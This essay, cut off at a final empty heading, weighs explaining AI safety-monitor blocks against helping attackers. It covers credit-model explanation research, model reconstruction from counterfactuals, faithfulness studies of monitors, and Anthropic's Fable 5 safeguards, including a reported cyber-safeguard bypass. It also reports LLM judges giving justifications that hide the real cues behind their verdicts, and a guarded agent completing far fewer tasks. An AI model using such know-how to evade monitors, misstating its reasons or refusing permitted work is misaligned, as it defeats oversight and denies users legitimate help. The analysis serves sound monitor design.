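How much an explanation reveals about a rule depends on the explanation's form and the rule's complexity. Suppose a lender accepts anyone for whom 2*a* + *b* is at least 100, where *a* and *b* are points for two factors. An applicant with *a* = 30 and *b* = 20 scores 80. If the lender refuses her without giving a reason, she learns only that she didn't meet the rule.

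Now suppose the lender also tells her the nearest point at which it would have accepted her, *a* = 38 and *b* = 24. She needed 8 more points on one factor and 4 on the other, and this two-to-one ratio reveals the weights. The point lies exactly on the line, so it also reveals the pass mark. She can work out the whole rule from one explanation, whereas with verdicts alone she would have had to apply many times.

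The boundary of a real classifier is usually curved and has many dimensions, so one explanation isn't enough to reconstruct it. According to *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), each counterfactual explanation gives a flat approximation of the boundary near one point. Many of these together can enclose a rounded boundary, much as flat panels can enclose a ball, and an irregular boundary takes more. The EU judges in the Dun & Bradstreet case suggested a similar kind of explanation. It is probably the most helpful kind for a refused customer and among the most revealing for a monitor to give out in large numbers.

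Other detailed explanations have a similar effect. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) compared copies of a classifier trained on its verdicts alone with copies trained on both verdicts and gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes in each part of the input. The copies trained with gradients were more accurate, and smoothing the gradients first left their advantage about the same. Blurring an explanation slightly may therefore give a monitor very little protection.

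Limiting how many explanations each user gets would help, but users can pool the ones they receive. Kroll and colleagues warn that even people who examine only the decisions made about them can often generalize to decisions about others. Naming only a policy category, such as "cyber", reveals much less than a detailed explanation because thousands of different requests get the same label.

### Putting a price on a reason

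In the earlier example, the monitor wrongly blocks about 5,000 requests and rightly blocks about 100. Suppose that, compared with a block that gives no reason, a specific reason lets half of the wrongly blocked users resolve the block, but also lets through one in ten of the harmful requests. The company then undoes 2,500 wrongful blocks and misses 10 more harmful requests. Giving the reason is worthwhile only if missing one harmful request is less bad than about 250 wrongful blocks (2,500 / 10).

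In general, if *W* is the number of wrongful blocks, *r* the share that the reason helps to undo, *H* the number of rightful blocks, and *e* the share that the reason helps to evade, then

break-even cost of a missed harm = *Wr* / (*He*), measured in wrongful blocks.

Making a reason vaguer raises the break-even only if it hinders attackers more than it hinders everyone else. If removing detail halves both *r* and *e*, the break-even stays at 250, and the company gets half the benefit and half the harm. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) notes that people often have only incomplete information about a classifier, so cases between full detail and none matter in practice.

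The table compares four options. The figures are invented, but they show how the choice can change with the stakes.

| What the company discloses | Wrongful blocks undone | Extra harms missed | Break-even | Best option if a missed harm costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reason at once | 2,500 | 10 | 250 | Under 167 |
| Specific reason a week later | 1,500 | 4 | 375 | 167 to 250 |
| Policy category at once | 1,000 | 2 | 500 | 250 to 395 |
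| Published totals only | 250 | 0.1 | 2,500 | 395 to 2,500 |

Delaying the reason means some harmless users no longer need the answer by the time it arrives, but it also gives attackers fewer attempts. Published totals, such as how many requests the monitor blocks in each field, help users only indirectly, when outsiders press the company to fix a monitor that blocks too many nurses. In this example, an immediate, specific reason is better than silence up to a cost of 250, but above about 167 a delayed reason is better than an immediate one. A company that considered only full disclosure and silence would miss the delayed option.

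Suppose a wrongful block costs the user $10 worth of time. Giving an immediate, specific reason is then worthwhile if a missed harm costs less than $2,500. A rude poem does far less damage, so the company should explain the block. But suppose one missed request in a million leads to an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. The average missed request then costs $1 million, as much as 100,000 wrongful blocks, and on these figures even publishing totals does more harm than good. If the wrongful blocks mostly fall on researchers who each lose $500 worth of work, a missed request costs only as much as 2,000 wrongful blocks, and publishing totals becomes worthwhile again.

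How rare harm is matters just as much. If one request in ten were harmful, the same monitor would rightly block 99,000 requests and wrongly block 4,500. With the same *r* and *e*, the break-even for a specific reason would fall from 250 wrongful blocks to about 0.25. A company could therefore sensibly explain blocks to ordinary users and say much less to accounts with a long record of dangerous requests.

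### What real attackers do differently

The calculation assumes that each person reacts once and alone. But an attacker who gets through can repeat the request or tell others how to do the same. If every successful evasion lets nine more harmful requests through, the break-even falls from 250 to 25. Fast retries make this worse, especially when the reason goes to an AI agent that can try again immediately.

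Some of the 5,000 harmless requests may also come from attackers, who can study a monitor by sending harmless requests and would receive a reason each time. Counting only the harmful requests that the monitor blocks therefore underestimates how many adversaries are reading its explanations.

Attackers can also make the monitor less useful without getting anything past it. Bambauer and Zarsky describe how more than a million people claimed on Facebook to be at the Standing Rock protest, after a rumor that the police were using Facebook to identify protesters. The false claims made the real ones useless as evidence. Human reviewers who already clear 50 harmless cases for every harmful one would be vulnerable to a similar flood of false alarms.

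In Hardt and colleagues' model, Jury also knows how much effort each change takes Contestant. An AI company can only guess how much effort an attacker needs to rework a request, and that effort falls as software gets better at rewording. But the model overstates the threat in one respect, because its Contestant always finds the best response, whereas many real people with bad intentions are careless or give up after one block.

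The hardest figure to estimate is probably the share of harmful requests that get through because the monitor gave a reason, which the example sets at one in ten. Contestant knows the whole rule from the start, so the model can't show how much a one-sentence reason helps an attacker beyond a block with no explanation. An attacker who can retry freely may learn most of what they need just from seeing which requests are blocked. If the reason helped only one harmful request in a hundred get through, the break-even would rise to 2,500.

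## Experiments on whether stated reasons are true and useful

The break-even calculation also assumed that half of the wrongly blocked users could resolve the block if they were given a specific reason. The real share would be much lower if the reasons were false, or true but useless. Researchers have tested both possibilities, first on credit models and more recently on language models and the people who check the models' output.

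### Reasons computed from a credit model

When a credit model is too complex for the scorecard method, a common substitute is the Shapley value, which divides a difference in scores among the factors that caused it. In 2022, Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo adapted the Shapley value to refused loans in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*.

Suppose a model gives a refused applicant a risk score of 50 and an approved applicant a score of 10. The two differ only in credit use and account age. The lender also runs the model on two made-up applicants, each with one applicant's credit use and the other's account age.

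| Credit use taken from | Account age taken from | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicant | Approved applicant | 10 |
| Refused applicant | Approved applicant | 30 |
| Approved applicant | Refused applicant | 15 |
| Refused applicant | Refused applicant | 50 |

If the lender switches credit use first, the risk score rises by 20, and switching account age then adds another 20. In the opposite order, account age adds 5 and credit use adds 35. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

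credit use = ½ × (20 + 35) = 27.5

account age = ½ × (20 + 5) = 12.5

The two values add up to the 40-point gap, and the lender would list credit use first. With ten factors, the lender would need up to 1,024 combinations (2^10), which a computer can handle easily.

The stated reason for a refusal can depend on which approved applicant the lender uses for comparison. Nair and colleagues list several options, including someone with nearly perfect values, someone typical, and the closest profile that the model would approve. In October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov's *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* measured how much a similar choice matters. They simulated credit records, trained a model on them and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant first with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the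 narrow passes that the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The main reason for refusal differed between the two comparisons for 32% of applicants.

Errors in the model mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the trained model with the true risk formula and kept the comparison group fixed, the main reason changed in only about 7% of cases.

In their most striking case, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with the broad sample, the overdue account was the main reason. The similar applicants all had overdue accounts too, but on average they used only 27% of their credit, so in that comparison credit use became the main reason. A lender could pick whichever comparison gives the less awkward reason without stating anything false. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warned of this kind of power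 over which reasons to give in 2019, in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*.

### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

Researchers also disagree about how to test whether a reason is faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare eight published tests. They prove that, among three of these tests, any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

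One test deletes the words that an explanation cites and checks whether the model's score drops. Another keeps only those words and checks whether the score stays high. Suppose a monitor blocks a message that contains two alarming phrases, either of which would be enough for a block. An explanation that cites only one of them fails the first test, because the other phrase still triggers a block, but it passes the second.

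Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is correct in general. "Faithful" only means that an explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, and someone still has to specify which claim. They think this should depend on the explanation's purpose, and they use adverse action notices as their example.

Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting her credit use alone would reduce her score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau had misreported her credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

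Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't a complete solution either. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one does nothing, so this method gives both a value of zero. Shanklin and colleagues leave that problem open, but they conclude that lenders should compare a refused applicant with someone close to the passing score.

The right test for a safety monitor's reasons probably depends on who will read them. A toxicologist whose request was blocked wants to know what to change, so the deletion test suits her. An internal reviewer who suspects that the monitor overreacts to a harmless word would learn more by submitting that word alone.

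### True reasons that don't help

Even a faithful reason may be of no use to the applicant. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) examined this using three public credit datasets and two standard explanation methods. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple model to the decisions on cases similar to the applicant's. Each explanation listed four factors. Cheon and colleagues then checked whether changing any one of those factors would have led to approval, counting only changes a person could make, which excludes becoming younger, for example.

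The table shows the results for logistic regression, a fairly simple type of model. All percentages are shares of refused applicants.

| Dataset (people) | SHAP listed no factor that would help | LIME listed no factor that would help | Changing one factor could be enough | No change could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity (5,842) | 77.3% | 92.7% | 41.0% | 22.2% |
| German credit (1,000) | 100% | 91.7% | 74.2% | 7.4% |
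| Give Me Credit (120,268) | 46.8% | 65.5% | 72.4% | 15.6% |

Part of the failure was unavoidable, because only 41% of refused applicants in the home equity data could have passed by changing one factor. SHAP listed such a factor for 22.7% of refused applicants, a little over half of those who had one. Removing unchangeable factors such as age from the lists raised the first figure only to 29.7%.

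A list of factors can also mislead someone about how much to change, or in which direction. With a more complex model, an applicant using 99% of his credit would have been approved if he had cut this to 66%, but not if he had cut it to 55%. Another, who earned $4,100 a month, would have been approved only if her income had fallen by at least $581. Lenders can avoid such results by building models in which improving a factor never hurts the applicant, a property that Nair and colleagues consider desirable.

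Unchangeable factors are less of a problem for users of an AI model, because they can change every word of a request. But when a monitor blocks a whole field by policy, a researcher in that field is like the 22.2% for whom no change would be enough. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation in such cases. An AI company could tell the researcher that her field is excluded, so that she doesn't keep rewording the request.

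An AI company could also check a suggested edit by running the monitor on the edited request before showing the suggestion to the user. That would make the advice much more reliable, but it would help an attacker as much as it would help a nurse.

### "Right Reason, Wrong Advice"

Companies and agencies increasingly use language models to write explanations. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested whether people who acted on these explanations would succeed on their next attempt.

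In one of his cases, a family applies for public housing, but its assets exceed the $100,000 limit and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies it. The language model Gemma-4-12B was given the rules and the application, but cited only the assets. A family that got its assets under the limit and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar used seven sets of rules. Four control access to computer systems, such as who may edit a document, and three are simplified versions of the federal rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. He drew 420 refusals from these rules, half with one reason and half with several. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations, with five attempts at each prompt. Another model extracted the facts each explanation cited, and a program checked whether some change to those facts would reverse the refusal without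 changing what the person had asked for. If so, Arunkumar counts the explanation as giving recourse. He also labeled 200 explanations by hand, and his labels matched the automated method's on 95% of them.

When a refusal has several reasons, fixing one reverses the refusal only if it also fixes all the others. In six of the seven rule sets, 95% to 100% of these refusals would have stood whichever single reason was fixed. The exception was a policy in which every reason depended on the user's role, so changing the role removed them all.

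Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the best models, gave recourse in 99% of the refusals with several reasons, while the small open models ranged from 23% to 70%. Every group of models did worse as the number of reasons grew.

| Share of explanations that give recourse | Two reasons | Three reasons | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 59% | 33% | 12% |
| Small open models, asked for every reason | 90% | 71% | 43% |
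| Open models that reason before answering | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Frontier models | 99% | 98% | 84% |

Checking whether the reasons were correct did not reveal these failures. In refusals with several reasons, a correct explanation was no more likely to give recourse than an incorrect one. When AI judges were asked whether the reasons were true, they rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved worked much better. With that question, GPT-6 Luna rated a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 67% for a weaker judge. A company that audits its explanations should therefore ask whether acting on them would lead to approval, and test the judge first.

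Asking three of the smaller models to tell the person what to change barely helped. Asking for every applicable rule raised the share of explanations with recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had room to improve. These figures are generous, because an explanation counts if *some* change to the cited facts would lead to approval, whether or not the model suggested it. When the program made the exact changes the three smaller models had proposed, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

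All these models could read the rules, but a chatbot explaining why a separate monitor blocked a request often can't. When Arunkumar gave Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, only the request and the decision, its share fell from 97% to 58%.

In a note on ethics, Arunkumar argues that agencies should give every reason when they refuse benefits, or at least state that more than one applies. An applicant who learns only one of three reasons may fix it, reapply, be refused again and lose months of aid. He warns that for access to computer systems, a full list can help an adversary probe the policy. His experiments did not measure how much it helps, but by his definition, an explanation that gives recourse contains the facts an attacker would need to change, so the risk exists wherever people can falsify those facts.

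His alternative, stating that more than one reason applies, could work well for safety monitors. If a request sets off both a cyber classifier and a biology classifier but the notice mentions only "cyber", a researcher might apply to the verification program for security work, gain access and then find herself blocked again. Telling her that a second restriction applies would warn her of this beforehand and reveal very little about either classifier.

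### Models explaining their own decisions

A monitor that is a language model can explain its verdicts, but there may be no written rule to check those explanations against. Researchers instead change the input and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the factors that affected answers to medical exam questions with the factors mentioned in the explanations. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on a Claude model's answers, about three times that of the next factor. The model's explanations never mentioned it but always mentioned vital signs, which had much less effect.

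*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that a model could better predict how another model would answer a changed question after reading that model's explanation of its original answer. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

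These findings are compatible, since explanations can be informative on average and still leave out the main cause in a particular case. An auditor can use explanations that are right on average, but a blocked user needs the explanation of her own case to be right.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested a system meant to improve explanations of money-laundering alerts by checking whether the change each explanation describes would alter the decision. The share of explanations that passed rose from 41% without the check to 58% with it, so about four in ten still failed. An AI company could use the same check on explanations for its reviewers, who aren't trying to evade the monitor.

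### Monitors that reason before a verdict

Some monitors write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This reasoning may not explain the verdict, which may have been determined before the monitor wrote anything.

A simple test is to have the monitor write its reasoning again and see whether the verdict changes. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), the verdict changed for about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 2.5% of verdicts on text changed, and that the length of the reasoning had almost no relationship to whether the verdict was correct. Both papers suggest that much of what monitors write may justify verdicts they have already reached.

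However, stable verdicts are weak evidence for this. Two careful people would also agree about an obviously harmful request, even if they worded their reasons differently. The second paper has better evidence, because its researchers could read the same verdict from the monitor's internal activity before it wrote anything.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points somewhat the other way. Researchers had models look for security flaws in code and found a pattern of internal activity associated with the models' written reasoning. Removing this pattern changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random patterns changed 5 to 11. The written reasoning therefore seems to have had some connection to the verdicts, though the margin is small.

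The clearest evidence of false reasons comes from language models that judge other models' answers. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labeled answers as written in 2025 or 1950. On one dataset, the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% toward the supposedly newer answers, and Gemini's by 4%. The judges' written justifications never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that other models were also sensitive to such cues, especially dates and education.

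An AI company could run this test on its monitor by submitting the same request many times and changing only the user's stated nationality. If the verdict changed but the monitor still cited dangerous content, the stated reason would be false and might hide discrimination. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) proposes several versions of the test, such as swapping the labels or revealing them only afterward.

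*ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a monitor's reasoning should apply the written policy correctly, and that its verdict should follow from the reasoning. Both are worth checking, and a reviewer can check them by reading. But a monitor whose verdict was influenced by nationality could pass both checks if it wrote a plausible argument based on the policy.

Requiring written reasoning for every verdict would also be expensive. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* found that reasoning cost about 100 times as much as a bare label, did not improve accuracy, and sometimes reduced it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, the reasoning monitor was more accurate overall, but only because of two image test sets.

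*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning raises overall accuracy but can reduce the share of harmful cases caught when the monitor is allowed very few false alarms. Monitors for rare harms have to work under that limit. Anthropic's two-stage action monitor showed a similar trade-off, but its fast filter was told to err toward blocking, so the reasoning in the second pass may not be the only cause.

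Writing reasons only for flags would be much cheaper. In the earlier example, the monitor flags about 5,100 of 1,000,000 requests. If a reason costs as much as 100 labels, explaining every flag would raise the total cost by about half, while explaining every verdict would multiply it roughly a hundredfold. But a reason written after the verdict can't have caused it, so the company would still have to test whether the reason was true.

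A monitor can also give its reasons to an AI agent, as happens in Claude Code. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) replaced the explanations that a guardrail gave an agent with irrelevant text. The agent's safety score rose by 3.46 points, but its task completion fell by 10.49 points. When the guardrail's predictions were inverted, the agent scored 90.1 out of 100 for safety and 13.7 for completing tasks. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a high safety score is no evidence that the reasons it received were true.

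### Whether reasons help human reviewers

Reading a monitor's reason may help a reviewer find the monitor's mistakes, or may just persuade the reviewer that the monitor is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with the help of an AI's answers. Their accuracy rose from 24.6% without AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding written explanations did not improve accuracy significantly compared with showing the answer alone.

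When the AI was wrong, people who read an explanation corrected the error only 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probabilities. When it was right, they agreed with it more often, 84.2% of the time against 75.8%. At these rates, explanations lead to more correct decisions than probabilities only if the AI is wrong less than about 28% of the time. In the earlier example, about 98% of a monitor's flags are wrong, so a reviewer's willingness to overrule it matters far more than their willingness to agree when it is right. The 28% is only a rough guide, because the study didn't establish that these differences were statistically significant, and reviewers who know that most flags are false would probably defer less.

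*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, including 76 that it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two best answers helped them when the AI was right, but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. They showed no sign of deferring to the AI, but did only about as well as people with no help.

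People did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). A court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, and the participants checked whether such cases met the legal requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. One likely explanation is that they were checking specific requirements, which made wrong recommendations easier to notice. A monitor could help its reviewers in the same way by quoting the passage it flagged and the policy it applied, instead of giving a reason they can't check, such as "this request appears to seek dangerous knowledge."

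Reviewers' confidence is a poor measure of their performance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that were hard to see. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident, and some had evidence of a defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

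Taking part in an agent's work may help people catch errors more than a better explanation afterward would. The 16 participants in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) could inspect and change each of an agent's steps, and they caught errors that a later review would have missed. This approach suits someone supervising one agent on her own spreadsheet, but not a reviewer with thousands of flags from strangers' work.

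These participants were looking for honest mistakes, whereas a safety reviewer also has to find deliberately disguised requests. An AI company could measure the effect of reasons in its own review queue by adding cases it already knows to be harmless or harmful. It would show the monitor's reason to half of the reviewers and only the flagged text to the rest, then count how many harmless users each group left blocked and how many attackers each let through.

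## What happened when companies explained blocks to users

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with one limit that users could not see, and reversed the decision within days. This created a rough, unplanned comparison of hidden and visible safeguards.

### The hidden limit

Most of Fable 5's new safeguards were visible at launch on June 9. Questions about cybersecurity or biology, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, were passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and users could see the switch.

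Anthropic planned a different approach to requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train the largest models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and the limit would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic could rewrite the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it worked, or add a small set of retrained weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The plan appeared in the model's system card, a document on its tests and safeguards, and Willison (2026) copied the passage before Anthropic removed it.

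The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still gives the company's motive, which was fear of speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but an unenforced rule gives an advantage to the developers most willing to break it.

A secretly weakened answer can do more damage than an unexplained block. Suppose a graduate student asks why her training run keeps stalling, and a safety classifier mistakes her run for a frontier project. The system gives her a plausible but poor diagnosis, and she may spend a week on it, whereas if it had blocked her, she would have asked someone else. She also can't report the mistake, because she doesn't know that a safeguard was involved.

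Protests began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes open-model researchers, a former White House adviser and former Anthropic employees, and notes that some critics were safety experts who usually side with the company. According to Understanding AI, people also worried that academics who test models would not know which version they were testing.

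Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Notifying users of a block does not address that complaint.

On June 10, Anthropic gave in and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff." It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would get a reason. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduced the next day, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, with very few false positives, so it could release the model sooner.

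This is plausible, but the claim of very few false positives came from Anthropic itself, and users could not have contradicted it if the limit had been hidden.

Later evidence is mildly reassuring about the effect of making the limit visible. By September, Anthropic listed frontier AI development among three categories in which it measured low volumes of false positives, so any extra mistakes the change caused were apparently either temporary or few. However, a low volume of false positives can still be a high rate. If the classifier blocked only 120 requests a day and 100 of them were harmless, the volume would be low, but five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

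### A bypass and a stricter classifier

Two days after the reversal, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cyber safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

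The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

False positives rose, as Anthropic had warned, but the rise it reported came from fixing a bypass of its cybersecurity safeguards, which had been visible all along. Within about three weeks, the company made one safeguard visible, withdrew the model and tightened another safeguard, so complaints from that summer can't be used to isolate the effect of visibility.

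They also can't show whether the notices helped anyone evade the monitor. Anthropic reported that before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. To measure the effect of notices, the company would have had to give some testers a notice and others an unexplained failure, then compare how often each group got through. It has published no such comparison.

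Anthropic's safety margin, the probably harmless requests it blocks, also limits how much a notice can help an attacker. An attacker who uses the notice to get a request just past the boundary reaches only material in the margin, not the dangerous material further in. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor because they were of this kind. A wider margin makes explanations safer, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

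### Publishing the rule instead of the reason

After the model's return, Anthropic also published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers were meant to block. It has four levels:

| Level | Examples | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block, until the company can better identify legitimate users |
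| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, analyzing how malware works | Allow |

This list often lets a blocked user tell whether the block was a mistake or intended. If she was debugging a web page, it was a mistake and she should report it, but if she was testing a client's network for weaknesses, it was intended and she needs to apply for special access. The list is much less useful at the low-risk level, where the monitor may be meant to either allow or block a request.

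Publishing the list probably does little to help people evade the classifier. An attacker writing ransomware already knows that Anthropic disapproves. The list doesn't show him which words or patterns trigger the classifier, and unlike a reason attached to each block, it doesn't change when he rewords his request.

### The August biology update

Biology users had the strongest grounds for complaint. An August update removed most of their fallbacks. Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Afterward, users could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork.

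The company checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It gave no figure for how often the new version fails to trigger, so outsiders can't tell how many more harmful requests now get through, if any.

Visible blocks probably helped cause this change, because people who saw the notice could complain, and some could leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). But Anthropic had promised narrower safeguards from the start, and might have made the change without the complaints.

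### What the published rates count

Several easily confused percentages circulated during these months. The independent ones come from *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, which collected the experiences of outside testers such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI.

| Figure | What it counts | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.03% | Traffic that the hidden limit would affect | Anthropic |
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback, at launch | Anthropic |
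| About 8% | Tasks in a collection of ten tests | Artificial Analysis |
| About 35% | Long tasks for AI agents | Agents' Last Exam |
| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI |
| 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks after the August update | Anthropic |
| About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per session, for some users of Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |

These figures can all be true. A session may contain many requests, so if the monitor independently flagged one request in 1,000, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests would include a flag. An average over all sessions also doesn't show who is affected. If 4% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back, the overall rate could still be under 5%.

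An average score can hide how much blocks affect particular tasks. In Vals AI's results, counting blocked requests as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

The higher science score includes answers from Opus 4.8, so users who accepted the fallback usually still got a correct answer. They lost more on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks the system diverted to Opus 4.8, although the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

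None of the figures in the table is a false positive rate, which would require someone to judge which blocked requests were harmless. Axios describes the 60% figure as a fall in interventions, but MacRumors (2026) describes it as a fall in false positives for users of Claude Code. If a monitor used to block 100 requests, 70 of them harmless, and now blocks 40, interventions have fallen by 60%. Those 40 could include all 30 harmful requests or none of them, so the number of false positives could have fallen from 70 to 10 or only to 40.

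### What a blocked user learns

*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a pop-up shown at launch to a user whose question about cancer misinformation triggered a fallback. According to the pop-up, the safeguards flagged most messages on cybersecurity or biology and "may flag safe, normal content as well." The user could tell that a monitor had intervened, but not which of the two subjects was the problem. A lender that gave "income or employment" as its reason, without specifying which, would probably fail the accuracy test in US credit rules.

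Developers get a more specific label. An early version of Anthropic's developer guide had three categories, and the late November version has five: cyber, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for other harms. The label goes to the developer's software, so the person who typed the request sees it only if the developer chooses to display it.

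The guide's most detailed advice concerns reasoning extraction. Anthropic explains that these blocks usually result from prompts that ask the model to write out its private thinking, and lists typical forms, such as a "reasoning" field in the output. It tells developers where they may have overlooked such wording and what to ask for instead. If a reworded request still fails, they can contact support with the request's ID number. Anthropic can be this specific because it offers a legitimate substitute, a summary of the model's reasoning. There is no such substitute for instructions for growing a virus, and a similar guide to rewording those requests would be dangerous.

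By October, Anthropic's help page also described the restricted topics and users' options. After a block, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. They can edit the message and retry, return to Fable 5, or turn off automatic switching so that a block pauses the conversation instead. They can also send feedback about a wrongful block, and security professionals can apply for verified access on Opus. The page doesn't describe an appeal against a single block.

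Feedback may improve the classifier for everyone months later, but it doesn't get the sender her answer. An appeal would require someone to decide her case. Few people would bother to appeal, since another model usually answers straight away as a fallback. The people who most need an appeal are those whose professional work is too difficult for that weaker model.

The user also doesn't learn whether her request was in the safety margin or in the core of what Anthropic considers dangerous, or whether her own message triggered the block. If the trigger was in an attached document, the advice to edit and retry can lead her to reword a question that was fine.

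One mistaken block can also affect later requests. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. For developers who have set up fallbacks, the system may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those responses include the name of the model that answered but not the usual switch marker, because no classifier blocked those requests. Software that checks only for the marker would miss them.

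### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to discourage probing. If a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, the company bills for it when the category is biology, frontier AI development or reasoning extraction, but not when it is cybersecurity or the general category. If the block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the request and the text already written, whatever the category.

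Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text). At that price, a blocked 400-token request costs 0.4 cents, and an attacker could send 10,000 of them for $40. The expense might slow down someone sending millions of probes, but it is trivial for anyone seriously trying to build a weapon.

Honest users can pay more per block than attackers, who can keep their probes short. A researcher's agent may need to send 100,000 tokens of papers and notes with each request, and one block would then cost her $1 before any discount for repeated text. If she has set up fallbacks, she also pays for the weaker model's answer.

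Limiting the charge to categories with few false positives is sensible, but a vaccine researcher whose field Anthropic excludes on purpose would still pay for a block that she would regard as mistaken. A fairer rule might waive the charge for a user's first few blocks each month. This would protect most people who trigger the monitor by accident, and attackers would need many accounts to benefit much from it.

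The billing rules leave out cybersecurity, which implies that Anthropic measures more wrongful blocks by its classifiers there. This fits the complaints from programmers.

### OpenAI and Google

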